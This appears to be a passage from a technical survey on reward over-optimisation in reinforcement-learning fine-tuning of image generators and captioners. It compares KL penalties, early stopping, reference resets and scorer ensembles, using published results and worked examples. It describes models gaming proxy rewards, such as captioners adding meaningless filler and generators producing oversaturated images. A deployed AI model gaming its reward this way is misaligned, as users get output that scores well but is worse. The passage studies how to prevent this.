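*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a theoretical objection to KL penalties. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the scorer's error, and examines the case where X is heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ax}$ with a > 0, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

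Their first theorem says that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof picks a very high reward t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, because outputs worth at least t now appear with probability c/t. The divergence is roughly

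$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 1. At t = 1,000, the construction raises this probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, with a divergence of about 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats, for at least the same gain. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 1 nat at both thresholds, so raising t does not make it negligible.

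A further theorem extends this from distributions of rewards to models that build a text piece by piece and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text, as a captioner trained on CLIPScore does. If true quality has light tails and the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, there are captioners with a very high average reward, almost no divergence from the reference model, and quality no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

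CLIPScore cannot produce it, because the score never exceeds 2.5, and a bounded score has no heavy tail in the formal sense. Kwa and colleagues themselves name a bounded reward as a way to prevent the failure. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, gives the size of the protection. If a score has a range of width M, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]\big| \le M\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}.$$

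With M = 2.5 and a divergence of 0.0001 nats, CLIPScore can rise by at most 0.018. The same inequality limits the damage to true quality if quality also has a bounded scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, average quality can fall by at most 10 points at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out. In the worked example, the exploit makes up half of the output at about 4 nats. A very small divergence therefore guarantees little harm, but it also leaves little room for improvement.

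The bound is less reassuring given ordinary scores, because most real pairs score below 1 and an adversarial image could in principle gain 1.5 points or more. If such an image had a reference probability of one in a billion, the threshold would be about 0.07, more than three times the threshold for the exploit in the table. An unbounded preference scorer would need a separate check of its tails.

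Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and of 16,000 sequences written by a chat model mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the random-input tests was ambiguous. They then searched for adversarial sequences with a method designed to break safety training. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Image-text scorers could behave differently from these text scorers, but the argument about bounded scores doesn't depend on these results.

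Light tails alone do not guarantee safety. Another theorem shows that quality grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if quality is unbounded, quality and error both have light tails, and the two are independent. The independence condition is doubtful for CLIPScore. The filler in the CLIPScore-trained captions made them worse, apparently without lowering the score, so error and quality are linked in those captions.

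Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimisation fails because the size of the errors depends on quality, even though errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, get errors with standard deviation 2, and all others get none. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so average quality returns to zero as one selects for ever higher scores. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why earlier researchers saw quality fall under optimisation although reward models seem to have light tails. This is the more relevant part of the paper for CLIPScore.

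### Experiments with and without the penalty

In an early comparison, *PRDP* (2024) tested its own training method, which has a built-in KL term, against Black and colleagues' DDPO without one. Both were trained for 250 epochs on 45 animal names, and the reward was an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt. DDPO came to produce similar images for all prompts, while PRDP's images still matched their prompts. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the result can't be attributed to the KL penalty alone.

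Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They used Flow-GRPO to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check objects, counts and positions, and a CLIP model to check colours. The second, for text, uses a text reader, and the third is PickScore. They tuned the penalty's coefficient to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, which gave 0.04 for the first two rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. Their measures included DeQA, a multimodal language model that grades visual defects.

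| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | | 0.63 GenEval, 0.59 text, 21.72 PickScore | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 | 5.25 |
| Text | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 | 5.13 |
| Text | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 | 5.32 |
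| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 | 5.92 |

The GenEval rows are the best evidence for the penalty, because both models reached the same reward. The DeQA grade fell by 1.30 without the penalty and by 0.06 with it, and the preference scores rose for the penalised model. The penalty evidently changed how the generator earned its reward as well as slowing it down. The learning curves are consistent with this, since the penalised runs started more slowly and needed longer training but reached the same high reward with image quality intact. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, though others dispute this. The judges are also reasonably independent of the reward, since none uses the object detector, though the aesthetic score relies on CLIP, as GenEval's colour check does. However, the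 aesthetic score fell slightly even with the penalty, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional exploitation on certain prompts.

PickScore is the closest of the three rewards to CLIPScore, but the quality metrics are little help in judging the penalty's effect there, because most of them rose with or without it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the evaluation metrics overlap with the reward, and the aesthetic score does use CLIP features. The penalty did prevent the loss of diversity mentioned earlier, in which different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Liu and colleagues showed this with sample images but did not measure it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

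### What equal accuracy can conceal

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined, prompt by prompt, the two GenEval models that Liu and colleagues had released, one trained with the KL penalty and one without. They generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts outside the training set, using the same random seeds for every model. They counted an image as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object, a stricter rule than GenEval's own. The reference model got 51% of images right, the model trained with the penalty 91%, and the model trained without it 92%.

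The penalty has no apparent benefit on this measure, but the two trained models' success rates differed by more than 10 percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts. The model trained without the penalty did better on 62 of these, and the model trained with it did better on 55. Success rates fell more than 10 points below the reference model's on ten prompts without the penalty, compared with one prompt with it. The table lists the number of correct images out of 32 for some of the extreme cases.

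| Prompt | Reference model | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| an orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |

Without the penalty, the images also took on the same pale background, and different seeds produced almost the same composition. The detector does not score backgrounds, so none of this lowered the reward. Zhang and Liu noticed the change in style by looking at the images. The accuracy figures could not show it because they came from the same detector as the reward, and the study had no human raters.

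The last three rows of the table show that the penalty can preserve the reference model's mistakes. When asked for "a brown orange", the reference model drew an orange-coloured one, and the penalised model continued to do so. The model without the penalty learned to draw a dried slice. The bear is more ambiguous. The reference model drew a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and therefore rejected. When Zhang and Liu checked the images against the label "teddy bear" instead, all of them passed. Someone who asks for a purple bear might be happy with a toy, so the penalty may have preserved a sensible reading that the detector was too narrow to accept. The reward alone doesn't distinguish this case from the orange, where the penalty preserved a mistake.

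The penalty did not limit the generator to what the reference model could already do. For 31 prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the reference model produced no correct image in 32 attempts. The penalised model succeeded on them 93% of the time. The reference model still had no success on eleven of these prompts after 128 attempts, and the penalised model solved those 92% of the time. Zhang and Liu suggest that many prompts failed for the same reason, that the model ignored the relation word, and that successes on some prompts corrected this for the others. Success on other prompts does not correct a reading tied to a single word, like the purple bear.

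The penalty was least effective at preserving diversity. Zhang and Liu compared eight images per prompt by their distance in the feature space of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The average distance fell by about a third, from 0.36 in the reference model to 0.24 in the penalised one. It also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so a drop in wrong images, which tend to be varied, does not fully explain the loss. The penalty probably still reduced the collapse, since the model trained without it produced near-identical pictures.

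### Slower learning

Besides preserving mistakes, the penalty slows training. He and colleagues measured this with the same generator and the GenEval reward. After 2,000 steps, GRPO reached 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with a penalty coefficient of 0.01. Both runs left out the division by the spread of rewards, a change that by itself slightly reduced exploitation. On the text task, the scores after 600 steps were 0.92 without the penalty and 0.86 with it. A user with a fixed computing budget may therefore get a clearly weaker model, even if the penalised run would eventually catch up.

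The downside of the KL penalty grew with its coefficient in a counting experiment by He and colleagues. They trained generators to draw one to nine objects and also tested them on ten, which was outside the training range.

| Training, 2,000 steps | Accuracy on trained counts | Accuracy on ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
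| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |

The smaller coefficient gave almost all of the improvement on ten objects, while the larger one blocked most of it. No universal value avoids this trade-off because, under the threshold formula, the right coefficient depends on the scale of the scorer and on how likely the exploit is under the reference model. A value tuned for one generator may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

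A slower run can also look safer than it is if it is measured too early. He and colleagues tested a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, with a coefficient of 0.04. Between steps 400 and 1,200, its GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but two preference scores outside the reward fell. PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96, below the reference model's 22.40, and the newer HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04. This pattern defines exploitation, and it appeared despite the penalty, although someone who had stopped at step 400 would have reported that the penalty prevented it.

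Still, the unpenalised run had a much lower HPSv3 score, 5.66 at a GenEval score of 0.94, compared with 10.04 at 0.90 for the penalised run. The rewards are close enough to suggest that the penalty reduced the damage as well as delaying it. Two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether quality would have levelled off or kept falling.

*iADD* (2026), a method for training image generators with rewards that include CLIP scores, was also tested with a KL penalty in the style of DPOK, an earlier method. The tests compared diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. The penalty made training more robust to exploitation, but iADD achieved a better trade-off between reward and diversity without it. So a KL penalty isn't necessarily the best way to retain diversity, even where it helps.

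### Penalising only suspicious images, and moving the reference

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, is designed to keep the protection without the slow learning. Its first change is to penalise only images whose reward looks suspicious, treating disagreement between scorers as a sign of uncertainty. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the others, gets a suspicion value of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. At first the KL penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest values. The percentage then grows or shrinks by a tenth when suspicion moves outside its recent range.

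The second change replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL term exceeds a small limit, or after 100 steps if it does not. A third, separate change increases the update for good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows GenEval results after 2,000 steps. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
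|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity change | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and did much less damage. But the version with only the two KL changes scored clearly below the reference model on HPSv3, and a good part of the full method's result came from the diversity change. HPSv3 is a better measure than Aesthetic Score or ImageReward because GARDO uses those two to help decide which images to penalise, although He and colleagues list them among their unseen metrics.

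Moving the reference weakens the guarantee in a way one can calculate. Suppose each stage of training reaches its optimum before the reference changes. The first stage multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after n stages

$$p_n(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{nR(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a coefficient of β/n. In the worked example with a coefficient of 0.05, the exploit's share is 0.5% after one stage, 23% after two and 94% after three. Actual stages are short and end far from their optimum, so the drift is slower, but the penalty no longer keeps the model close to its original starting point. An updated reference can therefore only delay exploitation. Lasting protection would have to come from the gate, which fails if the other scorers share the training reward's error.

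Results from longer training on the text task weakly support this reasoning. Between steps 600 and 1,400, GARDO's text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These declines are small and might also have occurred with a fixed penalty.

He and colleagues also trained a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2, which is fine-tuned from CLIP and so is more relevant to CLIPScore than a text reader. GARDO increased the reward faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and did better on scorers outside the training reward. In their sample images, GRPO tended to add unnecessary or unwanted details to raise the HPSv2 score. The result suggests that the approach works for a CLIP-based reward, but the evaluation again relied on automatic scorers.

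### Real data in place of the reference model

Another way to avoid preserving the reference model's mistakes is to compare the trained model with real images, and to reverse the direction of the divergence. The penalty becomes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

Mathematicians call this the forward KL divergence, and the ordinary penalty the reverse one. In the forward divergence, only the term $-\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log\pi(x)$ depends on the model, and minimising it means making real images likely, as in ordinary pretraining. In practice, one would mix imitation of real images into the reinforcement learning. The forward divergence averages over real images, so the penalty is large if the model stops producing some kind of picture that people make. This should protect diversity better than the reverse penalty.

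Against rare exploits, however, the forward penalty is much weaker. Suppose again that the exploit scores 0.20 above everything else, and that it never occurs in real data. If the model devotes a share s of its output to the exploit and otherwise matches the data, it gains 0.20s in reward and pays −β ln(1 − s). The best share is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\beta}{0.20}$$

for any β below 0.20. At a coefficient of 0.05 the exploit makes up 75% of the output, compared with 0.5% under the reverse penalty. The reason is that a real image becomes only slightly less likely when the model spends some of its output elsewhere, however bizarre the rest may be. To exclude the exploit, the coefficient must be at least as large as its score advantage, and its rarity gives no extra protection. Real data can correct a reference model that draws every orange in orange, but it would need a much larger coefficient to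 block a strange image that fools the scorer.

### What this means for captioners

The experiments above trained image generators. The UNC and Adobe team's captioner with CLIPScore as its only reward had no KL penalty, so its broken captions don't show whether a penalty would have helped. The formula at least suggests what to expect. For a caption w, the quantity inside the KL average is a sum over its words:

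$$\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} = \sum_k \log\frac{\pi(w_k \mid w_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_k \mid w_{<k})}.$$

The reference model here has learned to imitate human captions, so it gives meaningless endings a very low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives each of the four words in "motion stance ear stance" a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that the ending raises CLIPScore by 0.02. Making the ending near-certain adds 4 × ln 1,000, or about 28 nats, to the KL divergence, so it increases the penalised reward only if the coefficient is below about 0.0007. Making a true three-word detail near-certain, when each word has a probability of 1 in 100, adds about 14 nats. If the detail raises the score by 0.03, it increases the penalised reward at any coefficient below about 0.002. A coefficient between these two values would remove the filler and keep the detail. With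 other numbers, there might be no such coefficient, particularly if the detail is unusual or the filler consists of common words.

By the same calculation, a KL penalty would probably be less effective against false statements, such as the CLIPScore-trained captioner's mention of pasta. A captioner trained on human descriptions of food has no reason to give "pasta" a very low probability beside a plate, so the error would add few nats to the penalty, and a small gain in CLIPScore could outweigh them. For captions, a KL penalty would probably improve readability more than accuracy.

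## Early stopping, and whether a KL penalty does the same thing

Early stopping means using the model as it was before exploitation did much damage. The simplest method is to fix the number of updates in advance. A researcher can also track a metric outside the reward and end training when it starts to fall, or let training continue and choose a checkpoint afterwards. Black and colleagues did the last of these by hand for their sample images, picking each method's last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate.

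A further variant undoes part of the training. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their generator with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction $\Delta W$. One can shrink such a correction after training:

$$W(s) = W_0 + s\,\Delta W.$$

At s = 0 this is the reference model, and at s = 1 it is the fully trained model. Values in between usually give a milder version of training's effect, and trying several of them requires no further training. However, training never passed through these intermediate models, so one has to measure their quality separately.

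All these forms depend on the useful gains coming before serious exploitation. If the two come together, every checkpoint is either undertrained or damaged by exploitation. They also need a stopping signal that training is not exploiting.

### How gains and damage unfold

The most detailed measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model. Because the gold model defines true quality in this setup, they could track true quality throughout optimisation without paying people to rate every checkpoint.

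They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so it changes no weights. The other method was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

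where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

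Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. They think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and β measures this second kind of error. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Early stopping helps only with the second kind, since noise wastes some of the optimisation at every checkpoint.

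The formula also gives the width of the safe window. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and at x times that distance the remaining gain, as a share of the best one, is

$$x(1 - \ln x).$$

The gain is at least 90% of its peak for x between about 0.59 and 1.48. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On these curves, if the gold score peaked at step 1,000, stopping anywhere between about step 590 and step 1,480 would keep at least 90% of the best gain, but all of it would be gone by about step 2,700.

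The same shape appears with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a well-known symptom of exploitation, changed the trade-off between win rate and distance but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

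### Timings for images and captions

Image generators can fail much more abruptly than we would expect from these smooth curves. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev using the preference scorer HPSv2 as the reward. The reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward instead, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style.

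Hong and colleagues trained a different generator, Janus-Pro, on an HPS reward, and its metrics collapsed only after about 1,200 steps. The training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why the collapse came later. Still, a step budget from one paper can be several times too long for another setup, even with a closely related scorer.

The safe window can also differ between prompts within one run. Black and colleagues trained a single model on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward and no KL penalty. On one prompt, "four wolves in the park", they found significant over-optimisation within 25,000 reward queries (about 100 rounds of 256 images), and the Aesthetic Score dropped. They describe the effect as neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the model still produced high-quality images at 20,000 queries. A single stopping point would either end training early on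 the other prompts or allow some over-optimisation on the wolves prompt.

Captioners trained on CLIPScore may have almost no time to improve before their text degrades. Self-Cap's developers, whose captioning method is covered in the section on fluency rewards, report that such captioners degrade within a few steps. If that holds generally, the UNC and Adobe team's captioner probably gained most of its extra detail after its text had started to break down, and no checkpoint would have had the detail without the filler. In that case, a better stopping signal would not help, because early stopping requires such a checkpoint to exist.

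### Why the collapse may come so early

Wang and colleagues blame what they call an illusory advantage, which arises because GRPO divides score differences by the spread of scores within a group, so even tiny differences produce full-sized updates. As this account predicts, the run using HPSv2, whose scores were more tightly bunched than UnifiedReward's, failed sooner. But this is weak evidence, because the two scorers differ in many other ways.

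They also ran a more direct test, keeping UnifiedReward as the scorer but replacing each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it outscored. This substantially reduced the drift towards dark images, and GenEval accuracy rose slightly, from 67.3% to 68.1%. The scorer was the same in both runs, so the form of the objective evidently matters.

It is less clear that the test confirms their explanation. A win rate counts any gap as a full win, so tiny differences can still cause large updates. It does limit the influence of a single outlier. In a group of eight without ties, the largest possible advantage falls from about 2.6 to about 1.5. He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and saw only slightly less exploitation. Normalisation probably speeds up exploitation, so the window for early stopping spans fewer steps, but it is unlikely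 to be the main reason a scorer gives bad images higher scores.

### Finding a signal to stop on

A second scorer is the obvious signal for when to stop training, but its score can rise together with the reward, as it does in Wang and colleagues' results for FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPSv2.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
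| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 |
| UniGenBench (%) | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| GenEval (%) | 62.92 | 59.31 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 |

Judging by these before-and-after scores, a stopping rule based on any of the first four measures would not have stopped training. PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score may well score vivid pictures higher, as HPSv2 does. Wang and colleagues call these three measures independent because they were not used as rewards, but PickScore and Aesthetic Score are built on CLIP, as HPSv2 is, and ImageReward, like HPSv2, was trained on human choices between images.

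The last three measures check whether the image matches the prompt. Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses the multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify whether each image meets specific requirements. In a sample of 400, these classifications matched the majority view of five human annotators 83% of the time. The three benchmarks do not measure oversaturation itself, but they showed a warning sign that the preference scores did not.

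Even a good benchmark's average can hide the point at which some abilities start to get worse. On T2I-CompBench, scores for colour, shape and texture rose after HPSv2 training, but the score for counting fell from 61.9 to 56.3 and the score for placing objects correctly in the picture plane fell from 28.0 to 22.1. Tracking only colour and texture would have missed these declines. However, tracking many metrics and stopping when any one falls can end training unnecessarily, because some will fall by chance. With ten independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is about 40%.

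Distance from the reference model is a useful signal because it can be measured without a judge, and training can't inflate it the way it inflates a score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit found with one method does not carry over to another.

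Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the training data consist of M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The gain in quality over the initial model is then at most

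$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL budget in nats. Once K exceeds the logarithm, spending more of it cannot raise this limit, and it risks exploitation. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful budget only from about 9.9 to 14.5 nats. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons supported the square-root-of-a-logarithm form, with fits that explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

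This gives a reason to expect that even a well-funded preference scorer has a limited safe distance. The numbers don't transfer to images, where the KL penalty adds up divergences over denoising steps. CLIPScore doesn't even have a value of M to insert, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures, not quality comparisons.

### The dispute over equivalence

In one idealised case, early stopping and a KL penalty are exactly the same. Suppose training without a penalty changes the log-probability of each output at a rate equal to its score minus the current average score. After time t, the distribution is

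$$p_t(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{tR(x)},$$

which is the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1/t. Stopping sooner is then the same as choosing a larger coefficient. In the earlier worked example, the rare exploit's share of the output jumps from 7% at t = 33 to 69% at t = 50. A sudden end to the safe window is what one would expect from a rare exploit. Real training departs from this ideal because an update to a network's weights changes many outputs at once, so whether the equivalence survives in practice is an empirical matter.

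Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a language model with several penalty coefficients. Changing the coefficient didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the score level off earlier, so they called its effect "akin to early stopping". They had some evidence that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also restrains each update relative to a recent version of the model. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

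Black and colleagues cited this finding when they chose their checkpoints by hand, but did not test whether early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent for images. Their nearest comparison is with DPOK, a method from the same period that uses a KL penalty. At 20,000 queries, their unpenalised model scored higher than DPOK's reported results. But DPOK trained a separate model for each prompt and used different hyperparameters, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

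Liu and colleagues reject the idea that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Their penalised generator reached the same GenEval score as the unpenalised one and kept its image quality, but took longer to train.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal distance, while Liu and colleagues compared them at equal reward. Gao and colleagues also found that penalised models had a higher proxy score at the same distance. The table uses invented proxy scores and a gold curve that has the form Gao and colleagues used and peaks at 1.00.

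| Run | KL (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| No penalty | 64 | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| No penalty | 100 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| With penalty | 64 | 3.0 | 0.85 |

Both runs have a gold score of 0.85 at 64 nats, as Gao and colleagues found, but the penalised run is clearly better at a proxy score of 3.0, as Liu and colleagues found. However, stopping the unpenalised run at 25 nats gives the highest gold score.

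The usefulness of a KL penalty therefore depends largely on whether a high reward is valuable in itself. For Gao and colleagues, the proxy score is useful only as a guide to the gold score. GenEval measures correct content, which users want in addition to good image quality. A penalty that allows a high GenEval score without ugly pictures is therefore useful even if quality depends only on distance from the starting model. In Liu and colleagues' penalised run, the divergence stayed small and image quality stayed close to its starting level, which fits the pattern Gao and colleagues described. CLIPScore is closer to Gao and colleagues' proxy, since nobody wants a high cosine similarity for its own sake, but users do want the accurate detail it can encourage.

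Comparing finished models also doesn't rule out that early stopping does the same thing as a KL penalty. GenEval can't exceed 100%, so its score may level off while image quality continues to fall. The first unpenalised checkpoint to reach 95% could have produced much better images than the last one. If so, stopping there might have achieved much of what the penalty did.

Researchers could settle the question by training the same generator without a penalty and with several penalty coefficients, saving checkpoints often, and recording each checkpoint's reward, KL divergence and rating from an independent judge. If the ratings from all runs fall on one curve when plotted against KL divergence, Gao and colleagues' finding extends to images. For practical purposes, the penalty does more than early stopping if some penalised checkpoint beats every unpenalised one on both the task and independent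 quality. The unpenalised checkpoints should include models with scaled-back weights, and each setting needs several random seeds and its own tuned learning rate. For a captioner trained on CLIPScore, the two measures could be human ratings of correct detail and of readability, because CLIPScore itself is not a goal.

### What stopping leaves in place

Wang and colleagues object that shrinking or clipping the advantages weakens the updates but does not remove the incentive for unreliable gains in score. The same criticism applies to early stopping. The scorer still gives the exploit a higher score than a good image, so if someone resumes training on new prompts, the model is likely to move towards the exploit again.

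Retraining the scorer addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if researchers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh human feedback for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

The peak then lies k times further out and is k times as high, because each stage follows a full curve of its own. Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to stop holding beyond some number of stages. The method also requires new human judgements of the model's latest outputs, which is feasible for a preference scorer but removes much of the reason for using an unchanged CLIP model.

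Early stopping takes far less compute to tune than a KL penalty, because a single run with saved checkpoints provides many stopping points, whereas each KL coefficient needs a new run. It also works when the scorer is accurate. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for images with large JPEG file sizes, and it eventually produced nothing but high-frequency noise. Noise is hard to compress, so a more accurate measure of file size would not have helped, but an earlier checkpoint still generated recognisable pictures.

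## Ensembles of different encoders

An encoder ensemble combines several scorers with different encoders into one reward, whereas early stopping and a KL penalty leave the scorer unchanged. The premise is that if one scorer rates an output too highly, the others will not. This works only if the scorers make different mistakes and those that do not overrate the output are accurate enough to pull the combined score down.

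### Rules for combining scores

Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the scores that k scorers give to the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for training language models:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

The first is the mean, the second is the minimum, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement. A weighted sum is like the mean but counts some scorers more than others. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the median, and subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance.

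The table applies four of these rules to invented scores.

| Output | Three scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Exploit of one scorer | 0.95, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.717 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.552 |
| Exploit of all three | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 |
| Real improvement that one scorer detects | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.733 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.686 |

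When the scores are averaged, the output that exploits one scorer beats the ordinary output, because it gains 0.25 on that scorer and loses only 0.20 on the other two together. A fourth scorer that also gave it 0.60 would lower its mean to 0.688, which is too low to beat the ordinary output. Giving the exploited scorer a weight below 2/7 would also work, but three weights that add up to one can't all be below 2/7, so one would have to know in advance which scorer the model will exploit.

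The minimum blocks this exploit and, as Coste and colleagues point out, works as long as at least one scorer does not overrate the output. But the last row shows that the minimum and the median give no credit for a real improvement that only one scorer detects, and subtracting the standard deviation even penalises it. This is a serious drawback for captions, where the main reason to use CLIPScore is to reward details that other measures miss.

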